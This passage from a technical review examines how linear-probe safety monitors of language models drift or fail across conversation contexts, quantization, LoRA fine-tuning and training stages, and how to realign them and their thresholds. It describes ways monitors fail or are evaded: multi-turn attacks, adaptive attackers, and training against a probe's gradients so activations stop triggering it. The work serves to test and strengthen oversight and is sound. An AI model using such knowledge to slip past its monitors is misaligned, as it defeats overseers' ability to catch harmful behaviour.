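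These relations aren't safety concepts. Most monitors also use the residual stream, where the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from stories changed little between formats. Still, a developer who trains a monitor on multiple-choice questions and uses it on free conversation needs to test it on both. A successful steering test in one format is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept in another format.

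### Drift away from the assistant persona

If the role affects what other probes measure, a developer might monitor the role itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The axis is the model's mean activation when it answers as itself minus the mean over the characters it fully adopted. A high score on the axis means the model is close to its usual persona.

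Other language models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations of each kind. Scores stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing. They fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever language model played the user.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous answer. The number of turns doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. Long coding sessions may therefore show little drift, while one emotional message can produce a low score.

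Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low score predicts harmful behavior. They had the models answer an unrelated question as one of the characters and then asked a harmful question. The models gave harmful responses more often when their first answer scored further from the assistant. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so the score accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful response rates. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

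A falling score on the Assistant Axis may reflect a real change in the model's persona rather than a fault in the monitor. But a developer who sets the threshold using coding conversations will probably get many false alarms when people are merely discussing their feelings.

The researchers also used the axis to limit drift, with a method they call activation capping. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the lowest score allowed, then

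new activation = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, the method adds 2v when the score is 3, which raises it to 5, and leaves a score of 7 unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. The method also depends on the axis keeping its meaning throughout a conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues' steering results show that this isn't guaranteed for every direction.

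### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes for a real monitor that flags requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so the probes had to work on long inputs too, but the researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations. To make long test prompts, they combined short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

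Much of the difficulty comes from how a probe combines token scores. If it averages over 900,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token a relevance value a and a weight of eᵃ, then divides that weight by the sum of all weights to get the token's share of the score. If one token has a = 5 and the rest have a = 0, that token's share is 13% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.02% in one of 900,000.

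Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, as it does with the number of monitors. If token scores were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens would flag almost all harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. The real increase is smaller because token scores are correlated.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design takes maximums over several heads, which are separate scoring functions within one probe:

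score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and v_h is the weight vector of head h. Another design, the max of rolling means, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Averaging reduces the effect of single extreme tokens, while a harmful passage that fills a window keeps its full score. The researchers selected this design for further tests.

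| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
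| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked well but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Taking the max of rolling means performed nearly as well without any long training prompts.

### Multi-turn input and deployment

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, although the training data included some. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose becomes clear gradually. Another probe, which used the highest value of a moving average, missed 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The false-positive rates in the table's last column are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations. If that is the size, 11.5% is seven false alarms, which is too few for a precise estimate.

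These errors may occur because the harmful purpose is spread over several turns, so no single window scores high enough. Alternatively, the meaning of the probe's direction may have changed, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. Rescoring the same requests after harmless earlier turns would help distinguish the two causes.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They measured error rates on prepared test sets, not on the deployed monitor. When the probe passed only its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, the two together had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. None of the methods significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The study examined only users' inputs, so it doesn't show how well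 a probe would detect a problem partway through the model's answer.

### Rescoring fixed items after different contexts

Developers can turn Lampinen and colleagues' method into a routine test. They first collect reference items with known labels and score each one with no earlier text. The items can be questions with both possible answers for a factuality monitor, or harmful and harmless requests for a harmfulness monitor. Developers then add each item to many different conversations, using a separate copy of the conversation for each item, and score it again with the same frozen direction.

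The conversations should vary in length, topic, question format and the model's role. Some should include a story or a reference document, to separate the effect of reading a claim from the effect of having made it. The developer should report accuracy separately for items about the conversation's topic. If 95 generic items keep their correct ranking and five topic items reverse, overall accuracy falls only to 95%, even though the monitor has failed completely on the topic. If none of 59 independent topic items reverses, the developer can be 95% confident that the true reversal rate is below about 5%.

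Besides the ranking, the developer should check the false-positive and true-positive rates at the original threshold, in case all the scores have shifted together. If the frozen direction fails, the developer can train a new probe on items from several contexts and test it on a held-out context to see whether the information is still available. The training contexts should include some in which the true answer differs from the one the model's instructions or role call for.

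The test requires new items for each topic. A language model can draft them, as one did for Lampinen and colleagues, but people still need to check the labels. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. A developer can reduce this problem by also scoring claims the model makes naturally during the conversation, after people have checked which are true.

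## Frozen probes after a model update

Unlike a new context, an update changes the model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations even with no earlier text. To test whether a monitor still works after an update, researchers use a frozen probe to score the same prompts before and after.

### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan ran this test in June 2026 on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the monitors for harmfulness, privacy, high-stakes situations and refusal. The test included twelve updates.

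Five of them were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. A weight normally takes up 16 bits. With 8 bits it can have only 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16, so quantization slightly changes most weights. The designers of quantization methods try to keep the model's outputs as close as possible to the originals.

The other seven involved LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

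W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,584 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, then training adjusts 114,688 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Duan trained one such adapter for general instruction following, one for safety and one for removing personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter twice, once as a separate add-on and once merged into the weights. The last update was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which quantizes the model to 4 bits and then trains the adapter on top.

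Duan trained each probe at six layers and on five random subsets of the training data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subset is called a cell. Duan ran 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells, because three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen. Duan set three thresholds before the full run. A probe counted only if its AUROC on the original model was at least 0.75, a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more was a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update was an operational failure.

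| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
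| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all forms of quantization, 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) had a large drop. Whatever cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07 defines a large drop, fewer than 7% of cells had one after quantization, compared with more than 35% after each kind of fine-tuning. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the adapter.

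Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. Comparing QLoRA with the LoRA safety adapter alone would show how much of the difference comes from quantization.

The number of cells also makes the results look more precise than they are. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. Duan calculates the 95% interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, as if every cell were independent. A developer with a different fine-tuning dataset could easily see a rate outside that range. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with other random seeds, and the median changes in AUROC differed by at most 0.024.

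*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* supports the main contrast with a separate test. Its ordinary probes got clearly worse after small amounts of refusal training, but quantization alone did not cause a comparable drop.

### Why the privacy monitor failed most often

The rate of large drops ranged from 7.9% for the refusal monitor to 57.1% for the privacy monitor. These figures include quantization, which makes up a third of each monitor's cells and rarely causes a drop. Duan's counts can be used to estimate the rates for fine-tuning alone.

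| Monitor | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7.9% | 8–12% | −0.005 | −3 points |
| High-stakes | 21.0% | 31% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Harmfulness | 35.9% | 50–54% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| Privacy | 57.1% | 82–86% | −0.089 | −7 points |

A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore expect a privacy probe like this one to fail more often than not. The last column shows losses that are not visible in the AUROC. The high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell by only 0.014 at the median, but its detection rate fell by 12 percentage points. Each monitor had at most about 150 harmless test prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one or two false alarms, which makes the detection figures noisy.

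Part of the spread between monitors comes from their different starting AUROCs. On the original models, the median was 0.848 for the privacy probes and 0.993 for the refusal probes. If scores are normally distributed and an update shrinks the distance between harmful and harmless scores by 20%, the AUROC falls by 0.05 for privacy but only 0.02 for refusal, so only the privacy probe counts as having a large drop. Starting AUROC doesn't explain the whole spread, because the median changes correspond to a loss of about 31% of the distance for privacy and 8% for refusal.

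Duan offers two explanations for the rest. First, the privacy monitor has to detect concrete details, such as a name or a number, in text that otherwise looks the same, and the model may represent those details along low-variance directions that training easily disturbs. Second, some of the adapters directly changed how the model treats personal information. The second explanation is incomplete, because in a later experiment the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under all three updates tested, including safety training.

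The refusal monitor's stability may not generalize either. Duan found it stable even after safety training, but the probes in *Relative Representations*, which were built from the same prompt set (XSTest), deteriorated after refusal training. Duan also tested this monitor on the smallest of the four test sets.

### Drift or loss

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer separates harmful from harmless prompts, or because it separates them along a different direction. Duan calls the second case drift and argues that it explains most of the failures.

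The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the difference. Activations average (1,1) for harmless prompts and (3,2) for harmful ones, and the score is (2x + y)/2.24. Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x,y) becomes (−y,x). The averages move to (−1,1) and (−2,3), and both now score −0.45. The frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.5, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A new probe along (−1,2) would again reach 0.94.

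Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and measured how much of the loss they made up:

recovery = (new AUROC − frozen probe's AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen probe's AUROC)

The median recovery was 98%, so the information was still available to a linear probe. But retraining requires labeled examples, and a new probe may rely on different features from the old one.

The second test, realignment, keeps the old probe and uses no labels. The developer runs the old and new models on the same ordinary prompts, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt, x from the old model and x′ from the new one. The next step is to find a matrix A that maps the new activations as closely as possible onto the old ones:

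choose A to make Σ |Ax′ − x|² small, summed over all prompts

From then on, the monitor multiplies each new activation by A before applying the frozen probe. In the example, A would turn the activations back by 90 degrees. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted such maps with ridge regression, which can stretch and mix the coordinates but penalizes large entries in the matrix, and with the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections.

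Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that were not in the test data, and tested the maps on 216 cells. Of these, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all 111 others, which included 51 of the 54 privacy cells. With the best label-free map, the privacy probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

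Two control maps made the probes much worse. One was a random rotation, and the other was computed from shuffled pairs, which match each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Realignment therefore works because of the real correspondence between the two models.

The claim that all 111 cells were repaired depends on a lenient criterion. A repair counted if it restored half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would pass, although it regained only a fifth of its loss. Typical repairs were much better, but some individual ones may have been poor. The criterion also doesn't test whether the old threshold still gives the intended rate of false alarms.

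Shire and Kim describe less complete repairs in *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but in some cases the realigned probe did worse than the new probe or the frozen one. A developer should therefore keep some labeled prompts to check the realigned probe. Realignment also requires the old model's activations, so someone has to record them before retiring that model.

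### Predicting which monitors to recheck

Duan also tried to predict the drop in AUROC before testing the updated model. The predictor uses the kind of update, the monitor, the layer and properties of the original probe, such as its AUROC and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan tested it on unfamiliar cases by leaving out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time, and compared it with lookup tables that predict the average drop in similar cells. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

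| Left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved this in three. For a new monitor, the improvement was only 0.053. This narrow result is doubtful because Duan chose the best of 16 combinations of learning method and inputs but the best of only 8 lookup tables, and choosing from more candidates raises the top score by luck. The result for a new family of updates is more convincing. Most of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the cell. In one comparison, these alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding everything else raised it to 0.70.

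The predictor is meant to save effort by ranking which cells to recheck first. Rechecking the 30% of cells it ranked highest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But a developer with four monitors and stored test prompts can simply rescore every monitor. A ranking becomes useful when there are hundreds of directions, or when most of them don't have labeled test prompts yet. Duan also says the predictor must not replace a real measurement.

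### Persona vectors during pretraining

Quantization and LoRA start from a finished model. Studying how directions change over a whole training run requires checkpoints from every stage, which the OLMo developers publish. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can write coherent answers with and without the trait. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

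The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73°) with the vectors from the end of pretraining. The cosine then rose steadily, with the largest changes coming first. Some of the initial angle is probably noise, because models early in training produce fewer answers that pass the quality filter. If the early estimates were only as reproducible as those from 8 stories in *From Stories to Features* (an agreement of 0.43), and the final ones had an agreement of 0.90, a measured cosine of 0.3 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.48.

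Sadism became more common during early pretraining among the answers that defined the evil vector. Indirect forms of sycophancy, in which the model avoids challenging a problematic view, became rarer. Early and late vectors with the same name therefore partly represent different behavior.

Even so, vectors from early pretraining still steered the fully post-trained model. Post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The effect of steering toward evil and sycophancy fell mainly during DPO and little further during RLVR. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how strongly the model expresses a persona without erasing the direction from pretraining.

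The results mostly held up in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

These experiments tested steering rather than detection, and very different vectors can have similar steering effects. If a trait shifts activations by 3 standard deviations along the final direction, and noise is equal in every direction, a monitor using a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the final one would catch only about 8% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had to adjust the steering strength for each checkpoint, because typical activation size changed a great deal during pretraining. That change alone could make a threshold set at one checkpoint meaningless at another.

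### Harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints

In an exploratory research post, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final chat model. They computed each direction as a difference in means, with one direction for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, and one for harm in general. They used the same layer and the same source of harmless prompts for every direction.

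The general direction stayed similar, as measured by cosine, within each of three periods (early to middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) and differed more between them. Some of the differences between periods may only reflect larger gaps between the sampled checkpoints, but Maruyama and Pace consider the change from the base model to SFT large enough to be real. The pattern was nearly the same for all seven kinds of harm, and the average activation on harmless prompts changed at the same times. Training therefore seems to rearrange the whole activation space at certain points rather than revise the model's representation of each harm separately.

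Directions from one checkpoint were tested on all the others. Those from 1,000 and 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but much less well after post-training. Directions from about 80,000 steps onward worked well on both later pretraining checkpoints and the post-trained models.

In a control test, a direction from the untrained model, whose weights are random, also reached a high AUROC on later checkpoints. A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that a direction captures a learned concept. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so a probe can tell them apart by their words even in a model that has learned nothing. At the earliest checkpoints, the AUROC was above about 0.9 on ordinary test prompts but only about 0.6 to 0.8 after a language model rewrote them with different vocabulary. The comparison across checkpoints used the ordinary prompts, so the directions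 may transfer partly because they pick up word differences that remain after training.

### From base model to assistant

Other studies also found the largest change at the start of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probe directions for detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions of OLMo had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but the base model's direction had a cosine with them of only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. For a shift of 3 standard deviations and a 1% false positive rate, a monitor would catch 43% of cases if its cosine with the best direction were 0.72 and 56% if it were 0.83, compared with 75% for the best direction itself.

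According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the drift* carried frozen probes through the post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compared them with new probes at each stage. Most of the gap between the frozen and new probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. *The base case* found that frozen probes on OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B kept ranking prompts correctly, although thresholds drifted. The thresholds drifted less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model. Both papers are anonymous submissions still under review.

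New probes can also improve when the model is updated, so a frozen probe may become less accurate than a new one even if its own accuracy hasn't dropped. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes trained separately at each stage of OLMo-2-7B read information from the prompt with 0.787 accuracy in the base model and 0.953 after SFT. Accuracy then stayed about the same through the later stages. Wu and Wei found that the error of new truth probes on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 pretraining steps to 0.111 in the finished base model, and fell further after post-training. A developer who compares a frozen probe only with its own earlier AUROC would miss the gap between it and a new probe.

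On harmful requests, full post-training does not seem to damage frozen probes more than a small LoRA adapter does, even though it changes far more of the model. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes on 16 pairs of public models, including the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the layer they had chosen for each probe, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the probes. However, the false alarm rate at the old threshold changed for many of them. Llorente-Saguer's directions had also kept nearly the same AUROC between base and chat versions in three of four small model families.

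Several differences between the studies could explain why Duan's results look so much worse. Shire and Kim used the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan averaged over six layers, some of them early. Shire and Kim also tested only harmful requests, whereas privacy accounts for almost half of Duan's large drops. Narrow training on a small dataset may also distort the activations more than broad post-training does. Someone would have to run the same probes at the same layers through both kinds of update to separate these explanations.

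The amount of training is a poor guide to how much an update will damage a probe. Post-training rotates some directions by 30° to 45° but can leave the ranking of harmful requests almost unchanged. It can also weaken a particular monitor. Ying and colleagues' probes for sycophantic lies detected them less well in chat models than in base models, even after the probes were retrained.

### Training that uses the monitor's score

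Some updates use the probe itself as a training signal. A developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward so that the model learns to avoid a behavior such as reward hacking. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested such methods at Goodfire on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Training can lower the probe's score in two ways. It can make the model write different text, which is the goal, or it can change the activations for the same text so that the probe no longer responds. The second is most direct when gradients pass through the probe's score, because they give the direction in which to change the activations to lower it. In the reward-hacking experiments, training with these gradients substantially weakened the original probe, even though the model hacked less. When the researchers blocked the gradients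 and used the score only as a reward, the original probe remained largely reliable.

In most settings, Fel and colleagues could still detect the concept by training a new linear probe, as Duan could after ordinary fine-tuning. But Fel and colleagues also found cases in which the information survived only in a form that no linear probe can detect. A developer who trains against a monitor therefore needs a second monitor that is not used in training.

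### A general measure of drift

Testing every monitor requires labeled prompts. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a drift score that needs none and doesn't refer to any concept. The method runs the old and new models on the same prompts and computes the cosine distance between every pair of activations within each model. Fifty prompts give 1,225 distances. The drift is then

drift = 1 − rank correlation between the old distances and the new ones

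If the prompts that were close together before the update are still close together, the drift is near 0.

Across 23 pairs of base and chat models with up to 7 billion parameters, the average drift was 25.1%. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between activations, gave 12.9%. Raju interprets the higher figure as greater sensitivity, but the two measures have different scales, so a larger number doesn't by itself mean a better detector. In separate tests on 16 language models, quantizing to 8 bits caused 0.74% drift and quantizing to 4 bits caused 3.6%, which fits the small effects in Duan's benchmark.

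Other tests compared drift with an actual loss of accuracy. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, the drift score passed a 5% threshold before CKA did in 19 of them and at the same time in the rest. After changes made with LoRA, the methods detected a loss of accuracy nearly equally well, with an AUROC of 0.990 for the drift score, 0.987 for CKA and 0.988 for a measure based on the Procrustes method. But the Procrustes measure raised alarms in 38.7% of cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 6.5% for the drift score.

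The drift score can miss an update that makes a frozen probe useless. If the distances use all the coordinates, as the formula suggests, rotating the whole space doesn't change them. In the two-dimensional example, an update that turns every activation by 90 degrees would then have a drift of 0, even though the frozen probe would do no better than guessing. Drift can also be high when a probe still works, because activations can change a lot without changing along the one direction that a monitor uses. Raju didn't test whether drift predicts the failure of a safety probe.

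Raju also claims that a related score, which uses labels, predicts how well a model responds to steering, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. All the steering tests used sentence-embedding models, which don't generate text. Raju moved each sentence's vector along a probe's direction and measured how much that probe's accuracy fell. As in Ermellino and colleagues' experiment, this shows an effect on the probe rather than on a model's behavior, so the result may not carry over to chat models.

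### What remains unknown for frontier models

None of these studies follows a frozen probe through successive versions of a frontier model. The models they test have at most 32 billion parameters, and Duan's largest has 7 billion. The evaluation-awareness direction turned less in the larger OLMo model than in the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning changed directions much less than SFT did in the OLMo models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found no trend in the accuracy of a retrained probe during one 2,400-step reinforcement learning run on coding tasks, while the model's answers got worse. Frontier developers may train their agents for much longer and on more varied tasks, and these results don't show whether directions would stay in place under such training.

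It is also unclear how often developers leave a probe unchanged when they release a new model. Shire and Kim say their study assumes that developers do this. A company that retrains its probes for every release would avoid much of the damage that Duan measured, as long as its labeled data still represent the harms it wants to catch. Outside researchers can't check this, because they would need activations from both versions of the model. A developer could publish the AUROC and detection rate of frozen and retrained probes for each release without giving anyone access to the weights.

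## False alarms at a fixed threshold, and their repair

A frozen monitor consists of a direction and a threshold, and a model update can make the threshold unsuitable even if the direction still ranks cases well. In the two-dimensional example, harmless prompts score 1.34 on average, harmful ones score 3.58, and the threshold is 3.67. If an update raises every score by 1 standard deviation, harmful prompts still outscore harmless ones as often as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.94. But the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2% and detection rises from 46% to 82%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would get 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the update instead lowers every score by 1 standard deviation, the AUROC is still 0.94, but false alarms almost disappear and detection falls to 14%.

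Much smaller shifts also matter. At a 1% false-positive rate, an upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles the number of false alarms. The same shift has a larger proportional effect when the threshold is stricter. A shift of 1 standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by about 5 and a 1% rate by about 9. For the earlier list of 1,036 monitors, each set to a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, a shift of 1 standard deviation multiplies each monitor's rate by about 55. If all of them shifted this way and made independent errors, the share of harmless cases that trigger at least one alarm would rise from 1% to about 42%.

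### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim also measured how far the thresholds moved in their 16 updates of public models, which have up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe for harmful requests on the older model, using the average activation over the prompt's tokens at the layer where the probe worked best. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model.

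With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. The researchers therefore split the prompts 1,000 times, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, and averaged the results. Their main measure is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. They call a case damaged if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

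The first phase had seven updates. The researchers tested two of them on a second dataset as well, making nine cases in all, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase had nine updates, and three failed because two produced too many false alarms and one flagged too little. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
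|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 2 | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 2 | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
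| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest increase in the study. (The ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any case. In the last row, the monitor lost half its detections while its AUROC fell by only 0.004.

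Detection also rose in all ten cases with too many false alarms, so a developer who tested only harmful prompts would conclude that the monitor had improved.

Four of the ten are borderline, because their range of ratios across the 1,000 divisions includes 2. Shire and Kim also ran a stricter test, which compares how far the threshold missed its target after the update with how far it missed before, when only the choice of prompts could cause a miss. At a 1% target, the miss was clearly larger afterward in only two of the seven first-phase updates (Mistral and Gemma), but at 5%, where chance matters less, it was clearly larger in six. The evidence that thresholds move is therefore stronger than the evidence for the count of eight out of nine, which depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

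A looser target also changes which cases count as damaged. With a 5% target, false-alarm rates less than doubled in five of the eleven damaged cases, as one would expect from modest shifts. In the two-dimensional example, an upward shift of 0.3 standard deviations more than doubles a 1% rate, to 2.1%, but raises a 5% rate only to 8.9%. The shift still adds more than three times as many false alarms at the 5% target as at the 1% target.

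### Why the two phases can't be compared

Turning a base model into an assistant may move thresholds more than later updates do, but this can't be established from the study. The first phase had eight failures out of nine and the second had three out of nine, but several things changed between the phases at once. Every first-phase update started from a base model, and six of the seven ended in a chat model. The second phase consisted mostly of updates from one chat model to another.

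The input format changed as well. In the first phase, both models received the bare prompt text, without the template that normally marks the turns for a chat model. In the second phase, chat models received their templates, and the probe averaged only over the user's message. The main dataset also changed, from Aegis 2.0 to WildGuardMix.

Changes in format alone could account for some of the failures. In the second phase, both updates that caused too many false alarms also changed the text around the user's message. Llama 3.1 added a default system message, and OLMo 2 went from bare text to a template. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that used the last position of the template, none of the nine updates caused too many false alarms, and three made the monitor flag too little. They also selected new layers, so the repetition doesn't isolate the effect of the position,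 but it shows that whether a monitor flags too much or too little after an update can depend on how it reads the model.

The Mistral chat update is the only second-phase failure in which the input stayed the same, but the release changed both the model's weights and how it handles positions in the text. It is also the only one of the 18 cases in which the monitor flagged too little, and one case is too few to estimate how often that happens.

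Two independent studies suggest that probes can rank prompts about as well as before and still raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set, but at their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Shire and Kim point out that this share was higher in the distilled models. That increase is a sign of drift, but a high share alone is not, because the default threshold isn't set to give a particular false-positive rate.

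*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more generally. Its monitors score whole checkpoints rather than prompts. The researchers set them up on LoRA runs, then applied them to runs that changed all the weights, without changing the thresholds. The seven-dimensional monitors kept an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 and a low false-positive rate but missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. A one-dimensional monitor missed 48%.

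### Safety training and safety monitors

To compare kinds of update, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral base model on one general-instruction dataset and two safety datasets, using the same LoRA settings. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The other safety dataset had a larger effect, but it contained some of the test prompts.

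On every dataset, the errors were largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400 steps, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

A monitor can fail even when the model changes mostly in other directions, if the change is large enough. These updates moved the average activation on harmless prompts at an angle of more than 86° to the probe's direction, so nearly all of the movement did not affect the probe's score. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the movement had a length of 51, with each coordinate scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a cosine of 0.041 with the probe's direction. The component along that direction was about 51 × 0.041 = 2.1, toward the harmful side. For general instructions, it was about 0.04, away from the harmful side.

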